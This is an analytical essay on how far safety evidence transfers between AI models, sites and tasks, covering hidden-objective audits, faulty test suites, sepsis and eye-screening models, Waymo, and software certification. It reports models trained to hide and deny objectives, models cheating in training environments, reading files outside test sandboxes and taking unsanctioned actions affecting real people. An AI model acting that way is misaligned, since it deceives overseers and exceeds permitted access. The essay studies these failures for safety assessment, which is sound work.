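Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, trained a model to exploit errors in the scoring system used in its training. Four teams investigated it. The three with access to the model's weights and training data discovered the hidden objective, and the fourth, which lacked that access, did not. This is good evidence that a hidden objective can be found, but it comes from one model, and the researchers had put documents about the scoring errors into its training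 data. There may be no such documents to search when a fault develops by accident.

Planting a behaviour can also leave traces that make it too easy to find. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) studied models of 1 to 32 billion parameters that researchers had trained further on a narrow subject. It compared each model's internal activity on the first few words of unrelated text before and after this training. The difference was often enough to reveal the subject. Mixing ordinary text into the narrow training data removed most of the trace. An auditing method that depends on these traces could do well on models with planted behaviours and badly on models with broader training.

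In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) directly tested the effect of training. They planted 14 behaviours, such as excessive deference to users, in four ways each, which gave 56 models. Each way paired one of two methods of planting the behaviour (synthetic documents or example conversations) with one of two methods of training the model to deny it. An AI investigator then tried to identify each behaviour with different sets of tools. It found behaviours planted through documents more easily than those planted through conversations, and stronger training in denial made the task harder. Some tools that worked well on their own did not help the investigator.

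A success rate from a study such as *AuditBench* is an average over the researchers' mix of training methods. If an auditor finds 80 per cent of behaviours planted by one method and 30 per cent of those planted by another (invented figures), an equal mix gives 55 per cent, but a developer whose model resembles the second group should expect 30 per cent. A behaviour that emerged during ordinary reinforcement learning may resemble neither group, and *AuditBench* provides no rate for that case. Developers could help by testing auditing methods on accidental faults they have already found by other means.

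### Faults in the suite itself

A developer who reuses an evaluation suite on a different model also carries over any mistakes in the suite. In 2026 Anthropic traced four incidents to misconfigured test environments, all built by the same partner. Because the incidents have a common source, they are not four independent pieces of evidence about the models, much as Ariane 5's two identical units failed for one reason. They are still evidence about the models, which had to act on what the faulty environments allowed. Clean results from environments with a common builder also deserve less weight than the same number of independent results, until someone has checked the environments for the same fault.

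A setting that testers chose deliberately can still be hazardous. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a separate case in which Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 test runs. The UK AI Security Institute had left internet access on, which was then standard in its cyber tests but no longer is. Internet access is less risky when a model can do little with it. As models improve, testers need to review a suite's containment as well as the difficulty of its tasks.

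A smaller problem is that repairing a test between models makes their results harder to compare. While testing Fable 5.1, another of Anthropic's partners found that the model had read files outside its test environment in one of thousands of trials. A search of older records showed that Fable 5 had done the same without anyone noticing. The partner fixed the flaw before testing Opus 5. Anthropic points out that the Opus 5 result gives no evidence of what that model would have done before the repair, so the three models no longer have a common test.

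Anthropic also found that about half of its training environments for computer use either rewarded cheating or left openings for it. The company had tested new environments for such openings, but the older models it used could not find some of them, and it had not rechecked old environments after improving its methods. In later tests on unfamiliar computer tasks, Mythos 5.1 cheated in about 15 per cent of runs. Anthropic removed the faulty environments from future training until it could improve them. It has since found that weaker models discover more of these openings when given much more computing time and better prompts, so a developer can recheck an old environment before a stronger model uses it.

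## Moving a tested system to a new task, site or domain

A hospital that buys a disease-detection model, or a taxi company that sends its driverless cars to another city, usually uses the same model in new surroundings. The inputs may differ because the new site has different cameras or patients. Staff may respond to the output differently or be too busy to respond. The new users may define harm differently, so a result that counted as a success at the old site may be a failure at the new one.

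The harmful condition may also be more or less common, which can change what an alarm means even if the model works exactly as before. Brant, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India*, evaluated a Google system that looks for diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. It detected 97.0 per cent of severe cases (its sensitivity, s) and correctly cleared 96.4 per cent of the other patients (its specificity, c). If a fraction q of patients have severe disease, the share of alarms that are correct is

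sq / [sq + (1−c)(1−q)]

In the Indian clinics, 3.7 per cent of patients had severe disease, and about half the alarms were correct. With the same sensitivity and specificity, about a fifth of alarms would be correct if 1 per cent of patients had severe disease, and about three-quarters if 10 per cent did. A clinic with few severe cases might therefore reasonably reject a system that works well in another.

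### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is an extreme reaction to infection that can damage organs and kill. Epic Systems, which sells hospital record software, developed a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83. The AUROC is the probability that a model gives a higher score to a random patient with the condition than to a random patient without it, so random scores would give 0.5.

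Researchers at the University of Michigan tested a widely used proprietary sepsis prediction model on 38,455 stays at their own hospital in 2018 and 2019. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) reports an AUROC of 0.63. The model raised alerts in 18 per cent of stays but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 patients with sepsis. An alarm is supposed to help patients whom doctors have failed to give antibiotics in time, and only 183 of the patients the model caught were in this group.

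Part of the gap came from a different definition of success. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset from when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used clinical criteria and ignored scores that came after a clinician had already acted. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said Epic's analysis was not wrong, but the two sides disagreed about what sepsis is and when it starts. Because the study changed both the hospital and the definition, we cannot tell from its headline figures how much each contributed to the gap.

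Later studies show the effect of the hospital more clearly. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) pooled 22 studies of Epic's models.

| What the Epic model predicts | Epic's own AUROC | Pooled AUROC in outside studies | Range across outside studies and sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterioration on the ward | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.63–0.85 |
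| Sepsis (first version) | 0.76–0.83 | 0.65 | 0.54–0.72 |
| Unplanned readmission | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.51–0.76 |
| Need for end-of-life care | 0.89 | 0.76 | 0.71–0.82 |
| Missed appointments | 0.77 | 0.62 | 0.58–0.65 |

One of the sepsis studies covered nine hospitals in a single network, and its results ranged from 0.54 to 0.72. Their standard deviation is about 0.07, while the margin of error within each hospital was at most about 0.015, so random variation among patients explains very little of the spread. The deterioration model matched Epic's figure on average, but a hospital could still have found it much better or worse than that figure. Some of the lowest scores come from narrow groups, such as patients with COVID-19, where the population changed as well as the site.

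Epic's 95 per cent interval for the end-of-life model was 0.89 to 0.90, and every outside result fell below it. Such an interval accounts for variation between patients at the same hospitals, but not between hospitals. For a buyer elsewhere, the relevant sample size is three, the number of hospitals.

### Medical systems that kept their accuracy

Epic released a second sepsis model in 2022, which each hospital can retune on its own records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed 227,091 hospital encounters at four American health systems that had retuned and installed it. The AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with the 0.83 to 0.86 that Epic had reported, and the new model performed better than the old one at every site.

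The alarm threshold transferred much less well. To catch 60 per cent of sepsis cases, the University of Michigan would have to set the alarm at a score of 14, and Emory Healthcare in Georgia at 37. If Michigan used Emory's setting, it would catch less than 60 per cent of its cases. Even at thresholds chosen for each site, only 13 to 26 per cent of the patients flagged had sepsis.

Hospital procedures also affected whom the model could help. The model is unreliable in a patient's first hour unless a blood count is available, so the study left out patients who developed sepsis in that hour without one. They made up 10 per cent of sepsis cases at Emory and 30 per cent at Michigan, and the published accuracy figures exclude them. All four hospital systems had retuned the model, so the study also does not show how it would perform without retuning.

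Duke University's Sepsis Watch also did well in a new setting. *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation* (Valan, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) tested it on 205,005 encounters at four emergency departments in Summa Health, a community health system, and reported an AUROC between 0.906 and 0.960. This is strong evidence that the model can rank Summa's patients by sepsis risk, but the study used records from 2020 and 2021, so it did not test how Summa's staff would respond to live alerts.

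Google's eye-screening system had checked more than 600,000 patients in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu by the time of its evaluation. Brant and colleagues took random samples about once a quarter, for a total of 4,537 images from 45 sites. The system graded four severe cases as moderate, but all four still got a referral because it refers moderate cases too. Its developers had trained it partly on images from Indian hospitals, so the move to Tamil Nadu was a smaller change than it may seem.

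The accuracy figures apply only to images that the system and the human graders could read and on which three graders reached a consensus. The system rejected 21 per cent of images as unreadable, and 33 per cent of those from patients over 60. It refers patients with rejected images to a doctor, which is safe for them but adds to the doctor's work. A site with older patients would therefore get less benefit from the same model.

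Similar products performed much worse in a study in northern India. Duggal, Chauhan and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings*, invited five companies to have their systems tested on 250 local patients before any rollout. One company declined, and another, whose product the American regulator had approved, dropped out after an interim analysis showed too many false alarms. One of the remaining three systems found disease in 446 of 500 eyes, whereas the human graders found it in 133. The best system detected only 68 per cent of the affected eyes.

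The team installed that system at a rural health centre after its developer had improved it. There it caught 79 per cent of the cases that needed referral, but only 27 per cent of cases of macular oedema, a swelling that threatens sight. Agreement with human graders rose over the first few months, which Duggal and colleagues attribute largely to the local optometrist taking better photographs. Of 64 patients referred, nine went to see an ophthalmologist. Eleven of the others gave the harvest as their reason for not going. A safety case that assumes referral removes the risk would not hold at this site, however accurate the model became.

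### Waymo's new cities and vehicles

Waymo runs driverless taxis in more than ten American cities. Waymo's *Safe, Routine, Ready* (2025) describes its argument for entering a new city, which starts by comparing its driving there with a proven baseline. Engineers look for local peculiarities, adjust the software where necessary, and validate the result on real roads and in simulation. The company says it finds fewer of them with each new city.

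According to Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* (2025), the company applies the same analysis, with twelve acceptance criteria, before it enters a new area, introduces a new vehicle or releases a safety-relevant software update. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favaro, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) describes this as an assessment of the risk that remains in each new deployment. Approval for one city does not automatically extend to another, because the company has to gather evidence for each new application of the method.

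Waymo also limits exposure while it gathers that evidence. In July 2026, it was preparing to drive without a specialist behind the wheel in Denver, Las Vegas, San Diego and Tampa, with only employees as passengers at first. It was testing a new vehicle, the Hyundai IONIQ 5, with a specialist on board. Its Dallas service had opened to the general public by August, but Waymo still planned separate driverless tests on freeways there before taking passengers on them.

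Waymo publishes crash data by city. The mileage in the next table comes from its figures for December 2025 and June 2026, and the crash rates cover all driverless miles up to June 2026.

| City | Million miles by Dec 2025 | Million miles by June 2026 | Injury crashes per million miles: Waymo | Injury crashes per million miles: human drivers | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 68.6 | 92.1 | 0.56 | 1.95 | 71% |
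| San Francisco | 53.5 | 82.4 | 0.67 | 6.71 | 90% |
| Los Angeles | 37.9 | 67.1 | 0.86 | 2.49 | 65% |
| Austin | 10.7 | 21.1 | 0.52 | 3.25 | 84% |
| Atlanta | Not listed | 8.6 | 0.81 | 6.44 | 87% |

An earlier, undated version of Waymo's page gave reductions of 71, 89, 62 and 81 per cent for the first four cities, so the overall pattern has hardly changed.

Waymo's crash rate varies by a factor of 1.7 between cities, while the human rate varies by a factor of 3.4. The percentage reduction therefore depends heavily on how people drive in each city, or on how fully they report their crashes, since Waymo corrects for unreported injuries with a single national estimate. For a new city, a forecast of 0.5 to 0.9 injury crashes per million miles would be better supported than a forecast of 82 per cent fewer crashes, which is the figure for all five cities together. If people in that city had only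 1.5 such crashes per million miles, the reduction would be between 40 and 67 per cent.

The rarer the harm, the more driving it takes to confirm such a forecast. In September 2025, Waymo (2025) did not compare its Atlanta fleet with human drivers because the fleet had driven too few miles there. By June 2026 the fleet had had about seven injury crashes, while human drivers would have had about 56 over the same distance, which is a clear difference. The fleet had had no serious-injury crashes, but human drivers would have had only about two, and a fleet no safer than human drivers would have a 15 per cent chance of having none. Deaths are rarer still. Under the rule of thumb for failure-free tests, a fleet would have to drive about 300 million miles without a death to show a rate below one per 100 million miles, and that is more than Waymo had driven in all its cities combined.

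Waymo accumulates these miles only after it opens in a city, so they cannot justify opening there. Waymo says it uses its safety framework and safety case to decide whether a release is safe enough, and uses the crash data afterwards to check that process. It adds that good results build confidence that the process will work in new areas. Similar crash rates in five cities support that, at least for a sixth city of the same kind. But none of the five gets much snow, unlike Denver, and the human benchmarks leave out freeways. Waymo has also updated its software throughout, so the record covers a series of versions rather than one fixed system. Waymo did the analysis itself, but it used crash reports that American regulators require and publish, and other researchers can reproduce it.

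### When two simulators disagree

Developers can use simulation to test a system in a new city before any car goes there, but moving from a simulator to the road is also a change of site. Results can change even between two simulators. Borg and colleagues tested the pedestrian-warning system PeVi in two, and two-thirds of the failures they found in PreScan disappeared in Pro-SiVIC. Their search produced 400 dangerous situations in each simulator, and PeVi failed to detect the pedestrian in 57 per cent of them in PreScan and 59 per cent in Pro-SiVIC, so comparing only these totals would have made the simulators seem interchangeable.

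The passes matter more for a safety case. PeVi detected the pedestrian in 171 of the PreScan scenarios, but 38 of these became failures in Pro-SiVIC. None of the 164 passes in Pro-SiVIC became a failure in PreScan. So 22 per cent of the scenarios that someone relying on PreScan alone would have counted as safe were unsafe in Pro-SiVIC. Without a road test, nobody can tell which simulator is right.

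Much of the disagreement came from how the car and the pedestrian moved, not from PeVi's ability to recognise people. Of the 151 PreScan failures that disappeared, 106 did so because the car and the pedestrian no longer came dangerously close. The results from the two simulators also suggested different repairs. In PreScan, most failures occurred when the car was travelling above 68 km/h, while in Pro-SiVIC they depended mainly on the pedestrian's direction and speed. The only pattern in both was that PeVi failed in every scenario at 72 km/h or more. That finding is more likely to transfer than either simulator's failure rate, though it too comes from a single, very simple scene.

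Borg and colleagues recommend testing in several simulators. *Two is Better Than One* (2023) tried this with lane-keeping software and found that the combined results of two simulators predicted failures on a digital twin (a simulation of a particular vehicle) better than either simulator alone. The method gave priority to failures on which both simulators agreed, which suits engineers who want to find real faults without investigating false ones. A developer arguing that a system is safe should instead count a scenario as passed only if the system passes in both simulators. Two simulators can still share a mistake, so some of the scenarios also need testing on a track or road.

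### From chat to tools

Developers often test whether a language model refuses harmful requests in conversation. The same model may later work as an agent, with tools that let it send messages, change records or run programs. This changes both the task and what counts as harm, because a model that refuses a request in words can still do harm by carrying it out.

*Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) found that all six models tested sometimes refused a request in text while performing the forbidden action through a tool call. Even when prompts stressed safety, 219 such cases remained. A grader who read only the text would have recorded each one as a success.

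*Behavior Beyond Text* (2026) compared how five models behaved in chat and with tools, using 2,304 prompts. A model's refusal rate in chat was a poor guide to its safety with tools. In the worst cases, 66 per cent of the requests that a model had refused in chat led to unsafe tool behaviour. Suppose that model had refused 90 of 100 harmful requests in chat. Developers who assumed in their safety case that the refusals would carry over to tool use would expect at most ten unsafe actions, but there would be at least 59.

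The study also examined the internal signal that accompanies refusals in chat. In four of the five models, this signal was weaker when the model was choosing an action, and a weaker signal predicted an unsafe call. Strengthening the signal reversed only a minority of the unsafe calls in four of the models, mostly because the model then made no call at all. The weaker signal therefore seems to explain only part of the failure, and more training to refuse in chat may not fix it.

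Controls outside the model did better at limiting leaks. When Cartagena and Teixeira enforced rules on the agents at runtime, all six models leaked less information but attempted forbidden actions about as often. A developer could use this result to argue that the controls limit harm, but not that the model has become safer. The developer would also need to retest the controls with any new tool, since a rule about reading files would not cover sending email.

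A change of language calls for the same kind of comparison. The results for tools give no basis for estimating how much a refusal rate measured in English would change in Hausa or Bengali. Developers can give the model the same requests in English and the new language and count the ones it refuses only in English. They need fluent speakers to check the translations and grade the answers, because a bad translation can make a harmful request look harmless, and a grader who does not know the language well may mistake a confused answer for a refusal.

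### What a local check needs

The checks that exposed these failures used the new site's own inputs and defined failure by what mattered there. Most were not large compared with the original development. In Duggal and colleagues' study, 133 affected eyes were enough to estimate the best system's sensitivity at 60 to 76 per cent, clearly below the 85 per cent benchmark the American regulator set for an earlier product.

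If a sepsis alarm catches about 60 per cent of cases, a hospital needs around 92 cases to measure that rate to within ten percentage points (1.96² × 0.6 × 0.4 / 0.1² ≈ 92). At the case rates in Wong and colleagues' study, that many would arrive in about three days at Emory and three weeks at Oregon Health & Science University. During that time, the hospital can record the model's scores without showing them to staff. Someone must still establish which patients had sepsis, but the delay is short compared with years of relying on an alarm that misses two-thirds of them.

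Another advantage of a silent trial is that the alerts cannot affect which cases are counted as sepsis. Wong and colleagues counted a case only if a doctor had ordered cultures and antibiotics, and a live alert might prompt those orders and so appear correct. They found no significant change in the recorded rate of sepsis, which suggests that this effect was small. A silent trial cannot show whether staff will act on the alerts, so the hospital also has to watch what happens once the alerts go live.

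The successful transfers had several advantages that a buyer can look for. Google's training data included patients from the target country, the four health systems retuned Epic's second model on their own records, and Waymo adjusts its software to each city. Difficult cases could also be passed safely to a doctor in Google's case and to a specialist in the car in Waymo's. Sepsis Watch is a partial exception because it did well on another health system's records without any live use. None of these studies compared transfers with and without such advantages, and developers took part in several of them, so the evidence that these advantages cause success is weaker than the evidence that untested transfers can fail.

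A site can also change after a successful check, for instance when a clinic buys a new camera. Brant and colleagues' quarterly samples are a sensible precaution, but each contains only about eight severe cases. If the system's sensitivity fell from 97 to 85 per cent, a typical sample would contain about one more missed case than before, which is hard to distinguish from chance. To notice such a fall quickly, the clinics would need to check many more images or concentrate on the patients most likely to have severe disease, including those the system had graded as moderate.

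## Certifying the development process instead of the system

A hospital can check a sepsis alarm on its own patients in a few weeks, but a regulator with thousands of products to approve cannot test each one that thoroughly. Many regulators therefore look at how the developer works. In process-based certification, a system is approved because its developer followed a prescribed development process, whereas product-based certification depends on evidence about the finished system. Process-based approval looks easier to transfer to other systems, since a developer can follow the same process again.

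### What an assessor examines

Makers of aircraft software normally follow the DO-178C guidance. Engineers assign the software a level from A to E based on how its failure would affect the aircraft. Each level except E has a list of objectives, such as reviewing the requirements or tracing each requirement to its code and tests. Rushby (2011), in *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software*, counts the objectives in DO-178B, the previous edition.

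| Level | Worst effect of a software failure | Tolerable failures per flight hour | Objectives in DO-178B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 1 in a billion | 66 |
| B | Hazardous | 1 in 10 million | 65 |
| C | Major | 1 in 100,000 | 57 |
| D | Minor | No figure given | 28 |

Level A has only one more objective than level B, although its tolerable failure rate is a hundred times lower. None of the objectives involves measuring a failure rate. The assessor is often an engineer who works for the manufacturer but is authorised by the American regulator. At set stages of development, this engineer checks that the team has met the objectives and kept the records to prove it.

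The electronic safety standard IEC 61508 gives each safety function an integrity level from 1 to 4. In continuous operation, level 1 allows at most one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours on average, and level 4 at most one per 100 million hours. For hardware, engineers can support these numbers with data on how often parts wear out. For software, the standard sets out development and testing methods, which are stricter at higher levels, and the assessor checks that the developer used them.

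*Software safety* (Habli, Hawkins and Kelly, 2010) explains that standards rely on evidence about the development process because testing can't demonstrate the very low failure rates required. Statistical testing before release can show that software fails less than about once in 1,000 to 10,000 hours, but the worst aircraft failures must be rarer than once in a billion hours. A billion hours of testing would take about 114,000 years.

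Other standards, such as the British military standard 00-56 and the civil air-traffic rules known as SW01, require a safety case for each system. Independent assessors must then judge whether the argument is convincing for that system, which is harder than confirming that a list is complete. Requiring a safety case does not guarantee a good one. Rushby notes that an inquiry into the 2006 crash of a Nimrod military aircraft found its safety case worthless.

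### The case for judging the product

Wassyng, Maibaum and Lawford (2010) argue in *On Software Certification* that a good development process gives statistical assurance about all its products but no guarantee about any particular one. They compare relying on the process to trying someone for murder on circumstantial evidence alone. They also find it strange that regulators judge pacemakers by generic software process standards when they test baby walkers directly. A regulator measures the force needed to tip a walker over and is most unlikely to ask about the manufacturer's design process.

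Their example of baby walkers also shows that product tests can miss a hazard. The first stability tests could not have shown whether a baby would fall down the stairs, so regulators had to add others, and Canada eventually banned walkers. Choosing what to measure is harder for software. Wassyng and colleagues concede that engineers have not agreed on the essential measurements, and that software lacks the continuity of physical products. A program that handles the inputs 9 and 11 correctly may still fail on 10, whereas a beam that holds ten tonnes will also hold nine.

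Wassyng and colleagues take as their model the shutdown software at the Darlington nuclear power station in Ontario. In 1988, regulators were unsure whether to license it and asked for proofs of correctness, which filled more than twenty large binders. When the operator later redesigned the software, it agreed with the regulator beforehand on what to deliver. After the work was finished, the regulator picked one slice of the system and had the team walk through it. Wassyng and colleagues would go further and ignore how the team had worked if the final documents and software passed.

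Habli and colleagues also build the main argument around what the software does, but they point out that evidence about a product comes from a process, so they attach a small process argument to each item of evidence. A test result is worth little if the testers were incompetent or tested the wrong version. For a set of tests, the process argument might be that the testers were independent of the designers, that the test cases covered every safety requirement, and that the team ran them on the final code and the intended hardware. A general certificate of good practice would not establish any of these things.

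This arrangement makes it easier to see which claims transfer. If the same team tests a second product, the claim that the team is qualified still holds, but the claim that the tests cover every requirement has to be made again for the new requirements.

In *Assurance Cases and Prescriptive Software Safety Certification* (2013), Hawkins, Habli and colleagues applied both a prescriptive standard and an assurance argument to the software of an aircraft's wheel brakes and found both useful. The standard gives developers a tested list of evidence to collect, and they can use the argument to explain why that evidence supports the safety of these particular brakes. Kelly, in *Software Certification* (2014), also thinks it sensible to combine the two, because developers who rely only on their own arguments ignore the experience that went into the standards.

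### A standard as a safety case for a class of systems

Rushby suggests thinking of a standards committee's debate over what evidence to require as the construction of a generic safety case for a whole class of systems. Developers supply the evidence, but usually nobody has written the argument down. The argument can only be expected to hold for systems like those the committee had in mind. The developer of a different kind of system could meet every objective in the standard without making the system safe, and the assessor might not notice, because the assessor's task is to compare the evidence with what the standard requires.

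Rushby's best example is a rule for testing level A software. The tests must achieve a demanding kind of coverage called MC/DC, which roughly means showing that every condition in every decision in the code can change that decision's outcome. This makes the tests more thorough. It also forces developers to write very detailed requirements, because the tests must be derived from them, and it exposes code that no requirement calls for. A new technique could achieve the same coverage without these other benefits.

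*Scientific Certification*, a set of slides by Rushby, describes a tool that generates such tests automatically. To produce a test in which an autopilot enters "roll mode", the tool may put the autopilot on standby, where it copies its partner, and then command it to enter roll mode. The test counts towards coverage but doesn't exercise the complicated rules that an active autopilot uses to decide when to enter that mode.

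Neural networks are further outside the class. The program that runs SMIRK's pedestrian detector consists mostly of multiplication and addition and has few decisions, so testing it on a handful of images might cover nearly all of them. But what the detector recognises depends on millions of trained numbers, which this kind of coverage does not measure.

General standards work unusually well for aircraft. Passenger aircraft are fundamentally similar, and major innovations come 10 or 20 years apart, which gives committees time to revise the rules. Rushby doubts that general standards would work as well for medical devices, which vary much more. Even in aviation, the American regulator certifies only complete aircraft or engines, because many hazards come from unexpected interactions between systems.

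A process certificate can cover many systems because it contains little information about any one of them. Suppose, with invented figures, that a certified process leaves a dangerous fault in 5 of every 100 products, and that a faulty product fails once in 1,000 uses. All 100 products have the same certificate, so each buyer has a 5 per cent risk of getting a faulty one. If one buyer's product then passes 3,000 realistic tests, that buyer's risk falls to about 0.3 per cent, but the other 99 buyers learn almost nothing about their own products.

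### Whether more rigour means fewer failures

DO-178B demands more evidence of correctness where failures must be rarer, but does not explain why the evidence should have that effect. Rushby's explanation uses the chance that a piece of software is perfect, meaning that it would never cause a safety failure however long it ran:

P(failure) ≤ P(imperfect) × P(failure if imperfect)

Careful development lowers the first factor, and testing can show that the second is low. Nuclear regulators assume that software is imperfect, so they set the first factor to 1 and typically ask for tests showing that the second is below one in 1,000. Aircraft certification instead assumes that imperfect software will fail, which sets the second factor to 1, so it relies entirely on the development process. To meet the one-in-a-billion target, the chance that level A software is imperfect would have to be about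 one in a billion.

Rushby doubts that any process is that good. He estimates from recorded incidents that recent aircraft software may fail about once in 10 million hours, or more often. He also thinks the safety record is partly due to extensive testing of whole aircraft, for which developers claim no credit under DO-178B. By his rough figures, the standard may reduce the chance of imperfection only to about one in 10,000, which would still be a considerable achievement.

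One incident that troubles him happened in 2005, when two engines of an Airbus A340 shut down on the way to London because they were not getting enough fuel. The aircraft had two fuel computers, which compared their condition so that the healthier one could take control, but the one that took control could not send any data. The backup systems did not start because the computers had not reported that both had failed.

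When Rushby was writing, no crash of a passenger flight had been attributed to a software error. That changed with two Boeing 737 MAX crashes in 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people after flight-control software repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down in response to a faulty sensor. The software did what its requirements specified. Rushby had already observed that nearly all known failures of flight software came from bad requirements, whereas DO-178B mostly concerns whether the code meets its requirements.

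*Planning the Unplanned Experiment*, by the NASA researchers Graydon and Holloway, finds little compelling evidence that software safety standards work. Aviation's good record doesn't prove that they do, because careful companies might build safe software with or without a standard. Nobody has properly measured the correlation between standards and safety either, and serious accidents are too rare for easy comparisons. Habli and colleagues quote a 2001 assessment by McDermid, who found no support for the assumption that a standard's stricter levels produce software that fails less often. McDermid did not consider his assessment conclusive.

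A direct test would compare the number of dangerous faults found in software built to different levels. Companies hold the necessary records but have commercial and legal reasons to keep them private. Until somebody obtains them, Rushby's summary of the process-based approach, "we'll show how hard we've tried", is fair, because the effort probably helps but nobody can say by how much.

### What a certificate is worth when a device is reused

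Nuclear power stations increasingly buy ordinary commercial sensors that contain software. Manufacturers have little reason to disclose their designs to a customer who needs only a few, so an existing IEC 61508 certificate is attractive. In *The Role of Certification in the Safety Demonstration of COTS EDDs*, Guerra and Hinde discuss how far such a certificate can support a safety demonstration. They work for Adelard, a London consultancy that assesses these devices.

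They describe a model that connects process to reliability. Programmers make a certain number of mistakes per thousand lines of code, and each review or test catches some of them. If they make 20 mistakes, reviews catch 60 per cent and tests catch 80 per cent of the rest (invented figures), then 20 × 0.4 × 0.2 = 1.6 faults remain per thousand lines. Under fairly standard assumptions, the average time before a failure is at least

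eT / N

where N is the number of remaining faults, T is the time the device has been in operation, and e is about 2.72. After 10,000 hours, this gives a minimum of about 17,000 hours for a sensor with 1,000 lines of code, but only 340 hours for one with 50,000 lines. Both sensors could have the same certificate, because the verification methods that IEC 61508 requires do not depend on the length of the code. So even if a developer repeats a process perfectly, the resulting reliability may not transfer to a more complicated product.

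Certificates also rest on assumptions that are hard for buyers to see. A certifier may count a failure as safe if the device switches itself off, but that is the wrong judgement for a buyer who needs the device to keep working. The failure analysis may also assume a different temperature from the one at the buyer's plant. These mismatches are difficult to find because the supporting reports usually leave out how the certifier reached each conclusion.

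Guerra and Hinde report finding significant weaknesses in the development process of a system that already had a level 3 certificate. In another exercise, experts reviewed systems against level 2 but treated them as level 1 because they were not confident enough in the assessment. The two consultants recommend using compliance with a standard as one part of a justification, alongside evidence about the device's behaviour and a search for its weaknesses. Adelard sells such assessments, so it has a commercial interest in that advice. But a buyer doesn't need to trust Adelard to see that a certificate written before anyone chose the application cannot show that the device suits it.

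### Certificates for AI developers

ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is the main international standard for managing AI within an organisation. Auditors check whether the organisation has an AI policy, gives people clear responsibilities, assesses the risks and effects of its systems, audits itself and corrects the problems it finds. The certificate covers the organisation's management system, within a scope the organisation defines. The standard does not set a minimum accuracy for a model or a limit on its dangerous abilities.

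ISO/IEC 42001 is further removed from the product than DO-178C, which at least requires developers to review and test each piece of software. Anthropic, for example, announced its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate in January 2025, about a year before it released Claude Opus 4.6. The certificate may be a reason to expect Anthropic to assess the new model's risks, but it contains no information about what the assessment would find.

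The European Union's AI Act (2024) requires providers of high-risk AI systems to run a quality management system that covers, among other things, design, testing, data, risk management and the reporting of serious incidents. For most high-risk uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment and credit scoring, providers check their own compliance. Certain biometric systems need an outside assessor, called a notified body.

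The notified body assesses the quality management system and examines the technical documentation for each AI system that the provider wants approved. It can ask for further tests and, where necessary, get access to the training data and the model. It later returns to audit the quality system. One approved quality system can therefore support several products, but each product's documentation must also be assessed. This procedure is close to what Habli and colleagues recommend, though it applies to only a small part of the high-risk category. Providers that assess themselves must still examine each system's documentation, but no independent body confirms that they did it well.

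### Anthropic's claim about its training practices

Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6, published in February 2026, makes a much bolder claim about process. Its first claim is that any model Anthropic trains in the near future under its current standard practices is relatively unlikely to have "dangerous coherent misaligned goals", meaning goals that the model pursues consistently across many situations and that could lead it to commit sabotage. Like a process certificate, this claim covers models that did not yet exist when the report was published.

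Anthropic bases the claim partly on experience. People had used Claude Opus 4.5 and earlier models widely, and researchers inside and outside the company had looked for signs of such goals without finding any. Opus 4.6 resembled Opus 4.5 in its training and abilities, so Anthropic thought its goals were unlikely to be dramatically different.

The company also argues that its training does not reward seeking power. To check this, it had Opus 4.5 read the code of each reinforcement-learning environment and score, from 0 to 100, how strongly the environment encouraged a model to gain influence or pursue goals in the wider world. No environment scored above 18. The scan failed to run on 4 per cent of environments, according to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*, and Anthropic staff looked through those themselves.

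Anthropic's other reason comes from its deliberate attempts to create misaligned models. Small changes to its normal training did not readily produce a model with a coherent or well-hidden bad goal. Models that researchers had trained to lie about certain things usually admitted it when pressed. The team had to give the hidden-objective model described earlier intensive extra training to stop it from confessing. Most of these experiments used models weaker than Opus 4.6, so they are only modest evidence about it.

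Anthropic writes that this is "not a fully general form of argument" and cannot show in advance that all its future models will be safe. The argument works only if the model has a predecessor that had similar training, was not dramatically less capable and gave no serious warning signs in use. Anthropic also relies on an audit of Opus 4.6 itself and an argument that the model could not have hidden dangerous goals from that audit.

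METR mostly agreed with the claim but found significant problems with the reasoning. Its main objection was that Anthropic had focused on reinforcement learning, although misalignment might also arise in pretraining or in supervised fine-tuning, where a model learns to imitate example answers. METR dropped this objection after Anthropic revised the report in March.

A second objection remained. METR had seen confidential details of how the two models differed and judged the changes large enough that Opus 4.5's good behaviour provided no strong assurance about Opus 4.6. It wanted experiments showing that changes of similar size had not affected alignment in the past. METR classed this as a minor issue because the report's overall conclusion did not depend on it. It is the most important objection for transfer, because Anthropic's experience with Opus 4.5 has little bearing on Opus 4.6 unless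 the two models are similar.

Opus 4.6 did behave differently in some respects. When METR measured its time horizon, it cheated in 19 runs, compared with five for Opus 4.5, although the test setup and the checks for cheating were not identical. On another set of long programming tasks, Opus 4.6 cheated in more than 10 per cent of runs, probably over twice the rate for Opus 4.5. These results show that models from one company's successive training runs can differ noticeably in honesty, although METR did not regard them as strong evidence of a coherent bad goal.

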